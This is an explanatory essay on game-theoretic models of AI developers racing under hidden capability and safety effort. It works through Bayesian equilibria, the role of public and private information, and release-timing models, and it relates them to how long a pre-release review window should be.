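# Game-Theoretic Models of Developers' Hidden Safety Effort and Pre-Release Testing Periods

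## The release decision and what developers cannot see

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before they release it. Their staff, and sometimes outside specialists, look for ways the model could do harm and try to fix what they find. This work takes time, and a rival that does less of it can get to market sooner. Outsiders can see the release date and try the finished product, but they cannot see how much testing the company did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, models this kind of situation as a game of incomplete information, in which each player knows something that the others do not.

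In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). One modest form of restraint is a review window, an agreed period in which a developer tests a model and may not release it to the public. The United States, for example, has a 30-day window. How long should such a window be?

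The answer depends on how much testing the developer has already done, which nobody outside the company knows. Suppose a new model needs 60 days of testing. One developer did 45 days before the window opened and another did none, but outsiders cannot tell them apart. With a 30-day window, the first developer finishes testing in 15 days and then waits another 15. The second can release its model with only half the testing it needs, or less, because the window sets the earliest release date but does not require anyone to test.

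### Hidden types and hidden actions

A developer can be ignorant of its rival in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

A developer may not know how capable a rival's researchers are, what a month of delay costs the rival, or which faults the rival's tests have found. Game theorists call these private facts the rival's *type*. Alternatively, the developer may not know what the rival is doing. Effort that rivals do not observe is a *hidden action*. Disclosure helps with types, since a company can publish a capability score or open its accounts. It helps much less with actions, because a company can promise three months of testing, stop after one, and issue the same press release it would have issued after three.

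Harsanyi (1967) made nearly the same distinction in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. In his terms, players have *incomplete* information if they lack facts about the rules of the game, including each other's payoffs and resources. They have *imperfect* information if they know the rules but have not seen all the moves. A hidden type is a case of incomplete information, and a hidden action is a case of imperfect information.

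Fudenberg and Koh model hidden action between two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to full speed. In one version, a firm's internal capability becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. They find that a longer lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

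In most formal models of safety effort, rivals cannot observe a developer's type. They can work out from theory how effort depends on type, but they do not know how much effort that particular developer makes.

### Bayesian games

Hidden types create an infinite regress of beliefs, which can at first seem to make a game impossible to analyse. Developer A's choice depends on what A believes about B's cost of delay. It also depends on what A believes B believes about A's cost of delay, since that will influence B, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress before his work.

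Harsanyi avoided the regress of beliefs about beliefs by adding a lottery at the start of the game. In his example, two competing firms don't know each other's costs and finances, or how much the other firm knows about theirs. Harsanyi represented this uncertainty with four random draws. For each firm, one draw determines its costs and finances, and another determines how much it learns about its competitor. Both firms know the probabilities that govern all four draws, but each sees only the results of its own two. A single probability distribution now generates every belief about beliefs, so the players' uncertainty is about a move by chance that they cannot fully observe, which ordinary equilibrium analysis can handle.

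A game of this form is a *Bayesian game*. The AI race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, shows the parts, here with two developers:

- **Types.** Each developer has a capability *x*, its research strength before it gives anything up for safety. It knows its own *x* and not its rival's.
- **Common prior.** Both developers believe that chance drew each *x* independently and uniformly between 0 and a number *μ*, and both know *μ*.
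- **Plans.** A plan *s*(*x*) names a level of safety effort, between 0 and 1, for every capability that the developer might have had. The plan has to cover capabilities that the developer does not have, because the rival cannot tell which one it is facing and must respond to the whole schedule.
- **Payoffs.** The developer with the higher performance, *x* − *s*, wins the race. Its system then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the rival wins safely the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* (enmity) measures how much it minds losing.
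- **Equilibrium.** A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no type of any player gains by changing its plan, given its beliefs about the other players' types.

If *μ* = 1 and *η* = 1, losing is as bad as disaster, and the equilibrium plan is *s*(*x*) = *x*/2. A rival that follows this plan has performance equal to half its capability, *y*/2. A developer with capability *x* and effort *s* beats it when *y* is below 2(*x* − *s*), which has probability 2(*x* − *s*) under a uniform draw. A win is worth *s* on average and a loss is worth nothing, so the expected payoff is 2*s*(*x* − *s*). This is highest at *s* = *x*/2, the same plan the rival follows.

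The same algebra solves a familiar sealed-bid auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays its own bid. *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Reeves and Wellman, 2004) uses this example, with valuations spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each bidder bids half of what the object is worth to it. At full enmity, a developer in the race is in effect bidding performance, and its safety corresponds to the bidder's profit margin.

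A rival knows the rule, *s* = *x*/2, and that capability averages 0.5, so it expects a safety effort of 0.25. It cannot tell whether the true effort is 0.05 or 0.45.

After release, rivals can measure the AI model's performance. In equilibrium, performance is also *x*/2, so they can use it to infer the developer's capability and effort. This inference is reliable only if the developer followed the equilibrium rule. A developer with capability 0.6 should choose an effort of 0.3 and reach a performance of 0.3. If it cuts its effort to 0.1, its performance rises to 0.5. An observer who trusts the rule will then conclude that the developer has capability 1 and put in an effort of 0.5, which would make it the safest firm in the industry. In the game-theoretic model, developers don't gain from deviating, so this error never arises, but someone setting a review window for real companies has no such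 guarantee.

### Common priors and common knowledge

Harsanyi's lottery requires the players to agree on the odds. Under this assumption, called the *common prior*, all players start from the same probability distribution over types and differ afterwards only because each has learned its own type. Harsanyi knew that beliefs need not meet this condition, and Part III of his *Games with Incomplete Information* separates consistent games, where one basic distribution can generate everyone's beliefs, from inconsistent games, where none can. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* acknowledges that there has been controversy over how to reconcile the common prior with the ordinary theory of subjective probability, in which people may start from whatever beliefs they like.

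The missile race of the 1950s gives some reason to doubt the assumption that both sides share a prior. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper uses the episode to show how a side that thinks it is behind takes more risk. The two sides also had different priors, since Soviet leaders knew roughly what their factories could make and the American estimate was far too high.

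A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two developers may each discover privately that a certain kind of model is dangerous to release untested. Both know this, but neither knows that the other knows, so each may still expect the other to rush. If they read the finding aloud in the same room, it becomes common knowledge.

The method requires several things to be common knowledge. Reeves and Wellman list the available actions, the payoff function and the distribution of types, leaving only the type itself private. Emery-Xu and colleagues criticise earlier race models for treating capabilities as common knowledge, which they think unlikely in real races, citing the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bioweapons programme. Their own model hides capabilities but draws them from a "commonly-known distribution",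 so a developer that cannot see its rival's capability still knows precisely how uncertain to be about it, and knows that its rival knows this too. This assumption is convenient, and without something like it the regress returns.

### The testing game

A much smaller game, the testing game, shows why beliefs about a rival matter so much. Two developers each choose, at the same time, to Test or to Ship. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each cell is the row developer's payoff.

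| | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ship** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A developer that tests gets a payoff of 4 if its rival also tests, because both then sell a sound product to a public that trusts it. It gets 0 if the rival ships, because it has delayed its release and lost the market. A developer that ships gets 3 whatever the rival does.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will test with probability *q*. Testing then has an average payoff of 4*q* and shipping has a payoff of 3, so testing is the best choice when *q* is at least 0.75. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone tester had a payoff of 2 instead of 0, say because customers rewarded its caution, testing would be best when *q* is at least 0.5.

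When the payoffs are common knowledge, (Test, Test) is an equilibrium, because a developer that is sure its rival will test gets 4 by testing and only 3 by shipping. (Ship, Ship) is also an equilibrium, because a developer that is sure its rival will ship gets 3 by shipping and 0 by testing. There is also a knife-edge equilibrium in which each developer tests with probability exactly 0.75 and is indifferent between the two choices. Both developers prefer the outcome in which both test, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and therefore sets *q* at one half, will ship because it expects 3 from shipping and only 2 from testing.

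This game gives more reason for hope than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But that depends on one payoff in the table. If the payoff for shipping while the rival tests were 5 instead of 3, because the first to market kept a lasting advantage, testing would no longer be a best reply to testing, so (Test, Test) would no longer be an equilibrium.

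Which picture fits AI development depends partly on how bad and how likely the disaster is. Of the two patterns in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only restraint is when it is high. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, as in the testing game. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

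*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts numbers on the same structure. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each, and a safe player who faces an unsafe one earns 5.4. An unsafe player would earn 121.6 against a safe rival or 68 against an unsafe one, but loses everything with some probability. If the players must choose between always safe and always unsafe, both players being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria when that probability is between about 0.515 and 0.921. When it is 0.6, safety is the better choice if the rival is safe with a probability of about 0.68 or more, not far from the invented 0.75.

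The testing game can also include different types of developer. Suppose some developers are short of cash, so that shipping gives them a payoff of 5 whatever happens, and everyone knows what share of developers they are. These developers always ship. If their share is 20 percent and ordinary developers plan to test, an ordinary developer expects the other to test with probability *q* = 0.8. Its expected payoff from testing is 3.2, so it has reason to follow the plan. If the share is 30 percent, *q* is at most 0.7 and the expected payoff from testing is at most 2.8. Ordinary developers then ship, even in the 49 percent of cases where both developers are ordinary and would both have been better off testing.

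To say anything useful about the length of a review window, the models and the evidence have to answer three questions.

- How much safety effort do developers make in equilibrium when rivals cannot see it? The plan *s* = *x*/2 is one answer, for one set of assumptions.
- What does a common window change? It can stop a developer from shipping early. But if a developer can sit through the window idle and still collect 3, the testing game has the same payoffs as before, with "idle" in the place of "ship".
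- What happens when the payoffs are not common knowledge? Suppose that developer A puts the share of hurried firms at 20 percent, which favours testing, but believes that B puts it at 30 percent. A then expects even an ordinary B to ship, and so A ships as well.

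## One-shot models of safety effort with hidden capability

The plan *s* = *x*/2 holds for two developers at maximum enmity. Armstrong and colleagues solved the same race for any number of developers and any enmity between 0 and 1, in a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. To see how information affects the risk, they solved three versions: one in which no developer knows any capability, including its own, one in which each knows only its own, and one in which each knows everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck to the race, so that the best performer usually wins but not always. Their paper appeared online in 2023 and in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024. Its players are states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is the same.

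Both models are one-shot: each developer picks its safety effort once, and there is a single race. A disaster hurts everyone equally.

The number *μ*, the top of the range of capability, measures how much capability matters relative to cutting safety. A developer that abandons safety altogether gains at most 1 unit of performance. If *μ* is 10, differences in capability will usually be much larger than that gain, so cutting safety is rarely worthwhile. If *μ* is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on who cuts safety the most.

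### The equilibrium when capability is private

We assume that there are two developers and that the one with higher performance always wins. A developer with capability *x* that follows the equilibrium plan has performance *k*(*x*) = *x* − *s*(*x*), which we assume increases with *x*.

An easy way to find the plan is to let a developer with capability *x* consider copying the performance of some other type, *z*. It then beats every rival with capability below *z*, which happens with probability *z*/*μ*. Its own safety is whatever capability it has left over, *x* − *k*(*z*). If it loses, the winner is a rival with capability *y* above *z*, whose safe success is worth 1 − *η* to the loser. The expected payoff, multiplied by *μ* to keep it tidy, is

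*z*(*x* − *k*(*z*)) + (1 − *η*) × (the integral of *s*(*y*) from *z* to *μ*).

Differentiating with respect to *z* gives

*x* − *k*(*z*) − *z k*′(*z*) − (1 − *η*)*s*(*z*).

In equilibrium the developer should do best by being itself, so this must equal zero at *z* = *x*. There, *x* − *k*(*x*) is just *s*(*x*), and *k*′(*x*) is 1 − *s*′(*x*). The condition becomes

*η s*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)).

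The left side is what a developer gains by overtaking one more rival: it swaps a rival's safe success for its own, and it cares about the difference only to the extent *η*. The right side is what it pays, since it must accept lower safety in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A straight line through the origin solves the equation. Putting *s* = *ax* gives *ηa* = 1 − *a*, and so

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *η*).

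Other solutions include a term that grows without limit as capability approaches zero, which is ruled out because safety must stay between 0 and 1. When *x* is above 1 + *η*, the formula gives a value above 1, so the developer chooses 1, or complete safety.

A developer never gains by copying another type. Below the cap, the derivative above equals *x* − *z*, which is positive when *z* is less than *x* and negative when *z* is greater, so the payoff peaks at *z* = *x*. For instance, let *μ* = 1 and *η* = 0.5. A developer with capability 0.6 should choose a safety of 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.347. If it copied the performance of a 0.9 type, its chance of winning would rise from 60 to 90 percent, but its safety would fall to 0.3 and its payoff to about 0.302.

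With *n* developers the argument is the same, except that the chance of beating all the others is (*z*/*μ*) to the power *n* − 1. The plan becomes

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*η*),

again with a ceiling of 1. At full enmity, a developer with capability 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.3 against one rival and 0.12 against four.

In this equilibrium, weaker developers take more risks. A strong developer expects to win, so it can give up some of its advantage to improve safety. A weak developer wins only if its rivals are even weaker, so it has little to lose by neglecting safety.

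### No information and public information

Suppose now that nobody knows any capability. This sounds odd, since a company surely knows something about itself, but Armstrong and colleagues had in mind researchers who know their own resources and have no idea how hard the problem is. Every developer then chooses the same *s*, and with two of them each wins half the time. If one developer trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *ηs*. The cost is *ε* in the half of cases where it would have won regardless. Setting *ηs*/*μ* equal to 1/2 gives

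*s* = *μ*/(2*η*),

or *μ*/(*nη*) with *n* developers, and never more than 1.

When everyone's capability is public, the developers can see how far apart they are. Let Δ be the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader plays *s*, the runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning would then give it *s* − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − *η*)*s*. The leader can safely raise *s* until those two are equal, which happens at

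*s* = Δ/*η*,

with the usual ceiling of 1. Above that level the runner-up would cut corners and overtake.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety therefore depends on its lead rather than its own capability. At full enmity, a developer with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3 against any rival if its capability is private. If capabilities are public, it chooses 0.1 against a rival with capability 0.5, and 0.5 against a rival with capability 0.1. Revealing capability makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones less so, and the effect on average risk depends on how often each occurs.

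### How revealing capability changes the risk

The probability of disaster is one minus the average safety of the winner. For two developers, with the best performer always winning, the formulas give these values:

| *μ* | *η* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

When *μ* = 1 and *η* = 1, the winner's average safety is 1/3 under both private and public information. Under private information, the winner sets its safety at half its capability, and the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. Under public information, the leader sets its safety equal to the gap between the two draws, which averages 1/3.

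Lowering enmity to 0.5 breaks the tie, and revealing capability then cuts the risk from about 56 percent to about 42 percent. Keeping enmity at 1 and doubling *μ*, the importance of skill, also breaks the tie, but revealing capability then raises the risk from 33 percent to 42 percent. The risk when capability is public is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of *μ* to *η*. The risk when capability is private depends on the ratio of *μ* to 1 + *η*, so halving enmity changes it less than doubling *μ* does.

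The difference between private and public risk grows as skill matters more. Under private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both developers must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/*μ*². Under public information, a disaster requires only a close race, and the chance of that falls as 1/*μ*. With *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 percent under private information and 9.7 percent under public information.

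In the abstract of their report, Armstrong and colleagues state the finding more strongly, claiming that more knowledge of capabilities, whether a developer's own or others', increases the danger. This is true of the change from no information to private information, but the table contains a counterexample for the change from private to public information. In the body of the report, they concede that public information can be safer than private information when *μ* and enmity are both low.

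This matters for review periods because, if outside testers publish a model's capability score before release, rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are while they can still adjust. Under these formulas, publishing the score could help or harm, depending on two quantities that nobody has measured.

Adding developers usually increases risk. With *μ* = 1 and *η* = 1, going from two developers to five raises the risk under private information from 2/3 to 5/6. The winner of a five-way race is more capable on average (5/6 instead of 2/3), but it devotes only a fifth of its capability to safety instead of half. Risk also rises from 2/3 to 5/6 under public information, and from 1/2 to 4/5 with no information.

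Under private information, though, adding developers can reduce the risk when *μ* is large, because only the weakest developers then take risks and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them wins. With *η* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two developers to about 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but do not recommend splitting up research groups on that basis, since the new groups would have to forget what they knew about one another.

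### When a small lead does not settle the race

It is a strong assumption that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a *logistic contest function*, a rule that turns two performance levels into a chance of winning:

probability that *i* wins = *e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)).

The probability of winning depends only on the difference in performance and on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, a lead has no effect and each developer wins half the time. A developer that leads by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6, 88 percent at *m* = 20, and almost always at *m* = 100. As *m* grows without limit, the rule for deciding the winner becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, and the equilibria converge on the formulas above.

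Developers are safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting safety then improves their odds less. With no information, an exact formula gives the disaster risk. For *μ* = 1 and *η* = 1, the risk is zero at decisiveness *m* = 2, about 35 percent at *m* = 6 and 46 percent at *m* = 20, and it approaches 50 percent as *m* grows. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness under no information and private information, unless it is zero to begin with. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher at very large *m* than at very small *m*.

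As before, revealing capability makes lopsided races safer and close ones more dangerous. Decisiveness changes the balance between these effects, mostly by changing what happens in close races.

In the extreme case, two developers have equal capability and both know it. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* then raises a developer's chance of winning by *εm*/4. An extra win is worth *ηs*, but the developer loses *ε* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives *s* = 2/(*mη*), capped at 1. With *η* = 0.9, equal developers choose a safety of about 0.11 at *m* = 20, 0.37 at *m* = 6, and complete safety once *m* falls to about 2.2. When the better performer always wins, they choose no safety. A modest amount of luck therefore greatly reduces the danger that public information creates when developers are equal. Under private information,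 the danger comes from weak developers who happen to face weak rivals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these developers' behaviour changes more slowly as *m* falls.

A plot of the three risks against decisiveness, *m*, for *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9 shows that public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above it. This numerical result is for one pair of parameters, and the crossing point will change with them.

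The paper also gives a condition for public information to be the riskier of the two when the better performer always wins, and the printed version seems to contain an error. Both the 2023 working paper and the journal text of Emery-Xu and colleagues state it as *μ* > ((*η* + 1)³ + *η*²)/(3*η*). But their own limiting strategies lead to a square in place of the cube. When *μ* is at least 1 + *η*, private risk is (1 + *η*)²/(3*μ*²) and public risk is (3*μη* − *η*²)/(3*μ*²), so public information is riskier when

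*μ* > ((*η* + 1)² + *η*²)/(3*η*).

At full enmity, the threshold is 3 with the cube and 5/3 with the square. The table above agrees with the square and contradicts the cube, since public risk is 5/12 and private risk is 1/3 when *μ* = 2 and *η* = 1. The qualitative claim still holds, but anyone who uses the printed inequality will underestimate how often openness is the more dangerous option.

At the plot's parameters, *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, the limiting formulas put both risks at about 49.5 percent, with a difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. So although public information becomes riskier once *m* passes 6, its disadvantage must fade again as *m* grows very large. This fits an endnote in the working paper, where Emery-Xu and colleagues report that public risk declines mildly in their simulations once *m* exceeds 20. At least for these parameters, the argument for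 secrecy applies at intermediate values of decisiveness and is weak at higher values.

### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with one historical case for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public information. Their case of a large gap with private information is the American missile programme of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. Their case of a large gap with public information is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, and stayed out of the race.

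The space race is their example of a small gap that became public. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until October 1957, when Sputnik showed him that the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa's nuclear programme is their example of a small gap that stayed private. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not race to respond because they did not know how far it had got.

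The cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Each combination has only one case, the researchers chose it knowing the outcome, and other explanations are easy to find. Argentina and Brazil, for example, faced diplomatic pressure as well as a technological gap.

Decisiveness is even harder to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues use participants' confidence as a rough guide, reasoning that people who are sure how the technology works will also be sure that more effort wins. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments thought they knew what was required. Spending on the Manhattan Project grew to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with the Trinity test even though the physicist Edward Teller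 still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

By the same reasoning, *m* should be high when a new product is an iteration of an existing one. Many new AI models are iterations, which would suggest that decisiveness is high and openness is dangerous. But customers can switch and a trailing company can catch up with its next release, so a small lead at release may decide little. The model has a single prize and no second round, so it isn't obvious which value of *m* fits this kind of market.

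### When the loser also deploys

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits a race for a single decisive technology better than it fits commercial AI, where several companies release models within months of each other and any of them might cause harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety effort count as well, using a weight *γ* between 0.5 and 1. Overall safety is *γ* times the winner's effort plus (1 − *γ*) times the loser's. Only the winner's effort counts when *γ* = 1, as in the basic model, and both count equally when *γ* = 0.5.

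Sharing responsibility for safety lowers everyone's effort. At full enmity, with private information and the better performer certain to win, safety effort falls from *s* = *x*/2 to *s* = *x*/(1 + 1/*γ*), which is *x*/3 when the two developers count equally. A developer's own safety work now protects it less, because the outcome also depends on its rival's effort. Sharing also raises the risk directly, because the loser's effort now counts and the loser is usually the weaker and more reckless developer. With *μ* = 1, these effects together raise the probability of disaster from 2/3 to 5/6, as much as adding three developers would.

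Exempting a developer from a review agreement because it is unlikely to lead the market makes sense if only the leader's model can do damage. If trailing models are dangerous too, the agreement exempts the developers with the least reason to be careful.

### Models built on the number of firms

A newer group of papers focuses on market structure instead of information. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. Splitting the same pool of resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

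They find that beyond a certain number of firms, each one keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she teaches: a firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources can reduce risk when the number of firms is below the cutoff, because the firms spend some of the extra on safety, but it makes things worse when the number is above it.

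These results depend on how many firms there are and what they own. Neither the paper's abstract nor the UChicago Harris article mentions private information about rivals, so neither compares hidden with revealed capability. They do suggest a different use for a binding agreement. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and carefully, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

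Researchers disagree about how far rivals would follow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also uses a logistic contest, but his labs compete over arrival dates and choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research, while safety effort stays fixed. In his simulations, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound every lab. He adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works and may not reinforce restraint at all.

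Gan also needed a value for how strongly the contest rewards a lead. He had no measurement of it, so he assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research and chose the value that produces that split. This is reasonable in a calibration, but it shows how little anyone knows about such parameters.

The models also disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. In Gan's model, adding labs strengthens each lab's incentive to race, and total risk rises in his calibrated cases. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the danger appears as soon as there are two players, and each additional player makes recklessness less extreme. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which more firms mean more risk, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. Armstrong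 and colleagues' model can produce either result depending on *μ*, as the five-developer example showed.

Openness leads to restraint in Gan's model but to a collapse of safety in the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, because developers share different things. If every lab in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, extra speed would help all the labs equally and none could pull ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose together. In the older model, developers learn each other's capability but keep their work to themselves, so a developer that cuts corners still gets ahead, and two developers with equal and publicly known capability choose no safety at all. Publishing a test score is the second kind of openness, since it reveals a developer's capability without sharing the research behind it.

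### From safety effort to days

The one-shot models predict how much safety effort an unobserved developer will make, and how that effort changes with enmity, luck and the number of rivals. They rely on some heavy simplifications.

Only capability is hidden in these models, although the faults that a developer's testers have found would matter more to a review. A developer chooses *s* and knows precisely how safe that makes its system, so it never finds a fault halfway through testing and revises its choice.

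Each unit of safety also lowers performance by one unit, whether it comes from the first, easiest check or the last, hardest one. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive, and that it is also restrictive to assume developers know what their safety research achieves. They note that a risk-averse developer would reduce its effort further if it were unsure whether safety work would succeed. Decisiveness and budgets are also fixed from outside the model, and no developer can choose to publish its capability, spy on a rival or stay out of the race.

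Another difficulty is that these models do not include time. A review window that only makes everyone wait does not change any developer's *x* or *s*, so the same developer wins with the same safety, some weeks later.

A window in which developers really have to test is different, and the equations can be stretched to cover it. Neither paper does this, so what follows is an illustration. Take two developers with *μ* = 1, *η* = 1 and private information, and suppose that an inspector can enforce a minimum safety effort *f*. Developers with capability below *f* do the minimum. The rest solve the same equation as before, but starting from *s* = *f* at *x* = *f*, which gives

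*s*(*x*) = *x*/2 + *f*²/(2*x*).

With a minimum of *f* = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 67 percent to 46 percent. Every developer with capability above 0.5 now does more than the minimum, although none would have exceeded it without the rule. The strongest possible developer, with *x* = 1, chooses 0.625 instead of 0.5. Its weaker rivals can no longer gain as much by neglecting safety, so it needs less performance to stay ahead of them.

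If complete testing takes 60 days and each day contributes equally, a minimum of 0.5 means a 30-day testing period. But the 60-day figure is an assumption added to the model, as is the inspector's ability to tell testing from idling. The model also can't be used to choose sensibly between 30 days and 45, because it leaves out the harm to society from delay. A higher minimum is therefore always an improvement in the model, and the best is *f* = 1, which means testing until the system is certain to be safe, however long that takes. A model would have to include both time and the harm from delay to favor a shorter period.

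## Models of when to release

In release-timing models, each developer chooses a release date instead of a level of safety effort. A developer that waits has time to test, but its rival may release first. This can lead to *preemption*, in which a developer releases earlier than it would like to avoid coming second.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the release decision over two periods. Two firms each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. In the first period, each firm either deploys its system or holds it back for testing. In the second, a firm that waited either deploys its system or abandons it. Deployment immediately reveals whether a system is safe, because an unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released. The firm responsible then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. Testing is less reliable because it can miss a fault,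 and the rival firm doesn't see the result.

The model has five main quantities:

- *λ* is the chance that a firm's system is unsafe.
- *β* is the chance that testing finds the fault in an unsafe system. A safe system always passes.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 both systems are safe or both are unsafe.
- *α* is the share of the market that a firm keeps if it deployed first and its rival enters later. It lies between 1/2 and 1.
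- *L* is what a catastrophe costs the firm, on a scale where a safe system with no competitor earns 1 per period.

Firms that enter together split the market equally, and with it the profits and the liability.

Choi and colleagues assume that an untested system would lose money if there were only one period, so that (1 − *λ*) − *λL* is negative. Otherwise both firms would deploy immediately and have no financial reason to regret it. For most of the analysis they set *L* = 1 and weight the two periods equally, as do the examples below. With liability this low, the assumption holds only if the chance of an unsafe system is above one half, which seems implausibly high for a commercial product. If a catastrophe cost the firm 99 times its profit, any risk above 1 percent would satisfy the assumption.

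Let *p*₂ be the probability that both systems are safe, *p*₁ the probability that one particular firm's system is safe and the other's is not, and *p*₀ the probability that neither is safe:

*p*₂ = (1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*), *p*₁ = (1 − *ρ*)*λ*(1 − *λ*), *p*₀ = *λ*² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*).

A firm's expected payoff over the two periods is then:

| First period | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both deploy | *p*₂ + 1.5*p*₁ − *λ*/2 |
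| Firm deploys, rival waits | (1 + *α*)*p*₂ + (1 + *β* + (1 − *β*)*α*)*p*₁ − *λ* |
| Firm waits, rival deploys | (1 − *α*)(*p*₂ − (1 − *β*)*p*₁) + the larger of 0 and *p*₁ − (1 − *β*)*p*₀ |
| Both wait | *p*₂/2 + *βp*₁ − (1 − *β*²)*p*₀/2 |

In the first row, two firms with safe systems each earn a half in both periods. If only the firm's own system is safe, it earns a half in the first period and 1 in the second, because its rival has withdrawn. In the third row, a firm has passed its own test but seen its rival's system fail, and must decide whether to enter anyway. The last row assumes that a firm whose test finds nothing will deploy, which holds only if the test is reasonably precise.

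### Why similar systems make the race worse

If tests are perfect (*β* = 1), the firms learn nothing from early deployment that they would not learn from testing, so their combined earnings are highest if both wait.

A firm that deploys early while its rival waits expects to lose 2*λ* − 1 in the first period. In the second period it gains (*α* − 1/2)*p*₂, because it keeps more than half the market if its rival enters the market. If the rival also deploys early, the two firms split the first-period loss, so each loses half as much for the same gain. When the gain is larger than the full loss, each firm deploys early whatever the other does, although both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. When the gain is smaller than half the loss, both wait. When the gain is between half the loss and the full loss, there are two equilibria, one in which both deploy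 early and one in which both wait.

Take *λ* = 0.55 and *α* = 0.8, so that the first-period loss is 0.10. The gain from going first is 0.061 if the risks are independent and 0.135 if they are perfectly correlated, and the payoffs are:

| *ρ* | Both deploy | Firm deploys, rival waits | Firm waits, rival deploys | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.299 | 0.310 | 0.288 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.225 |

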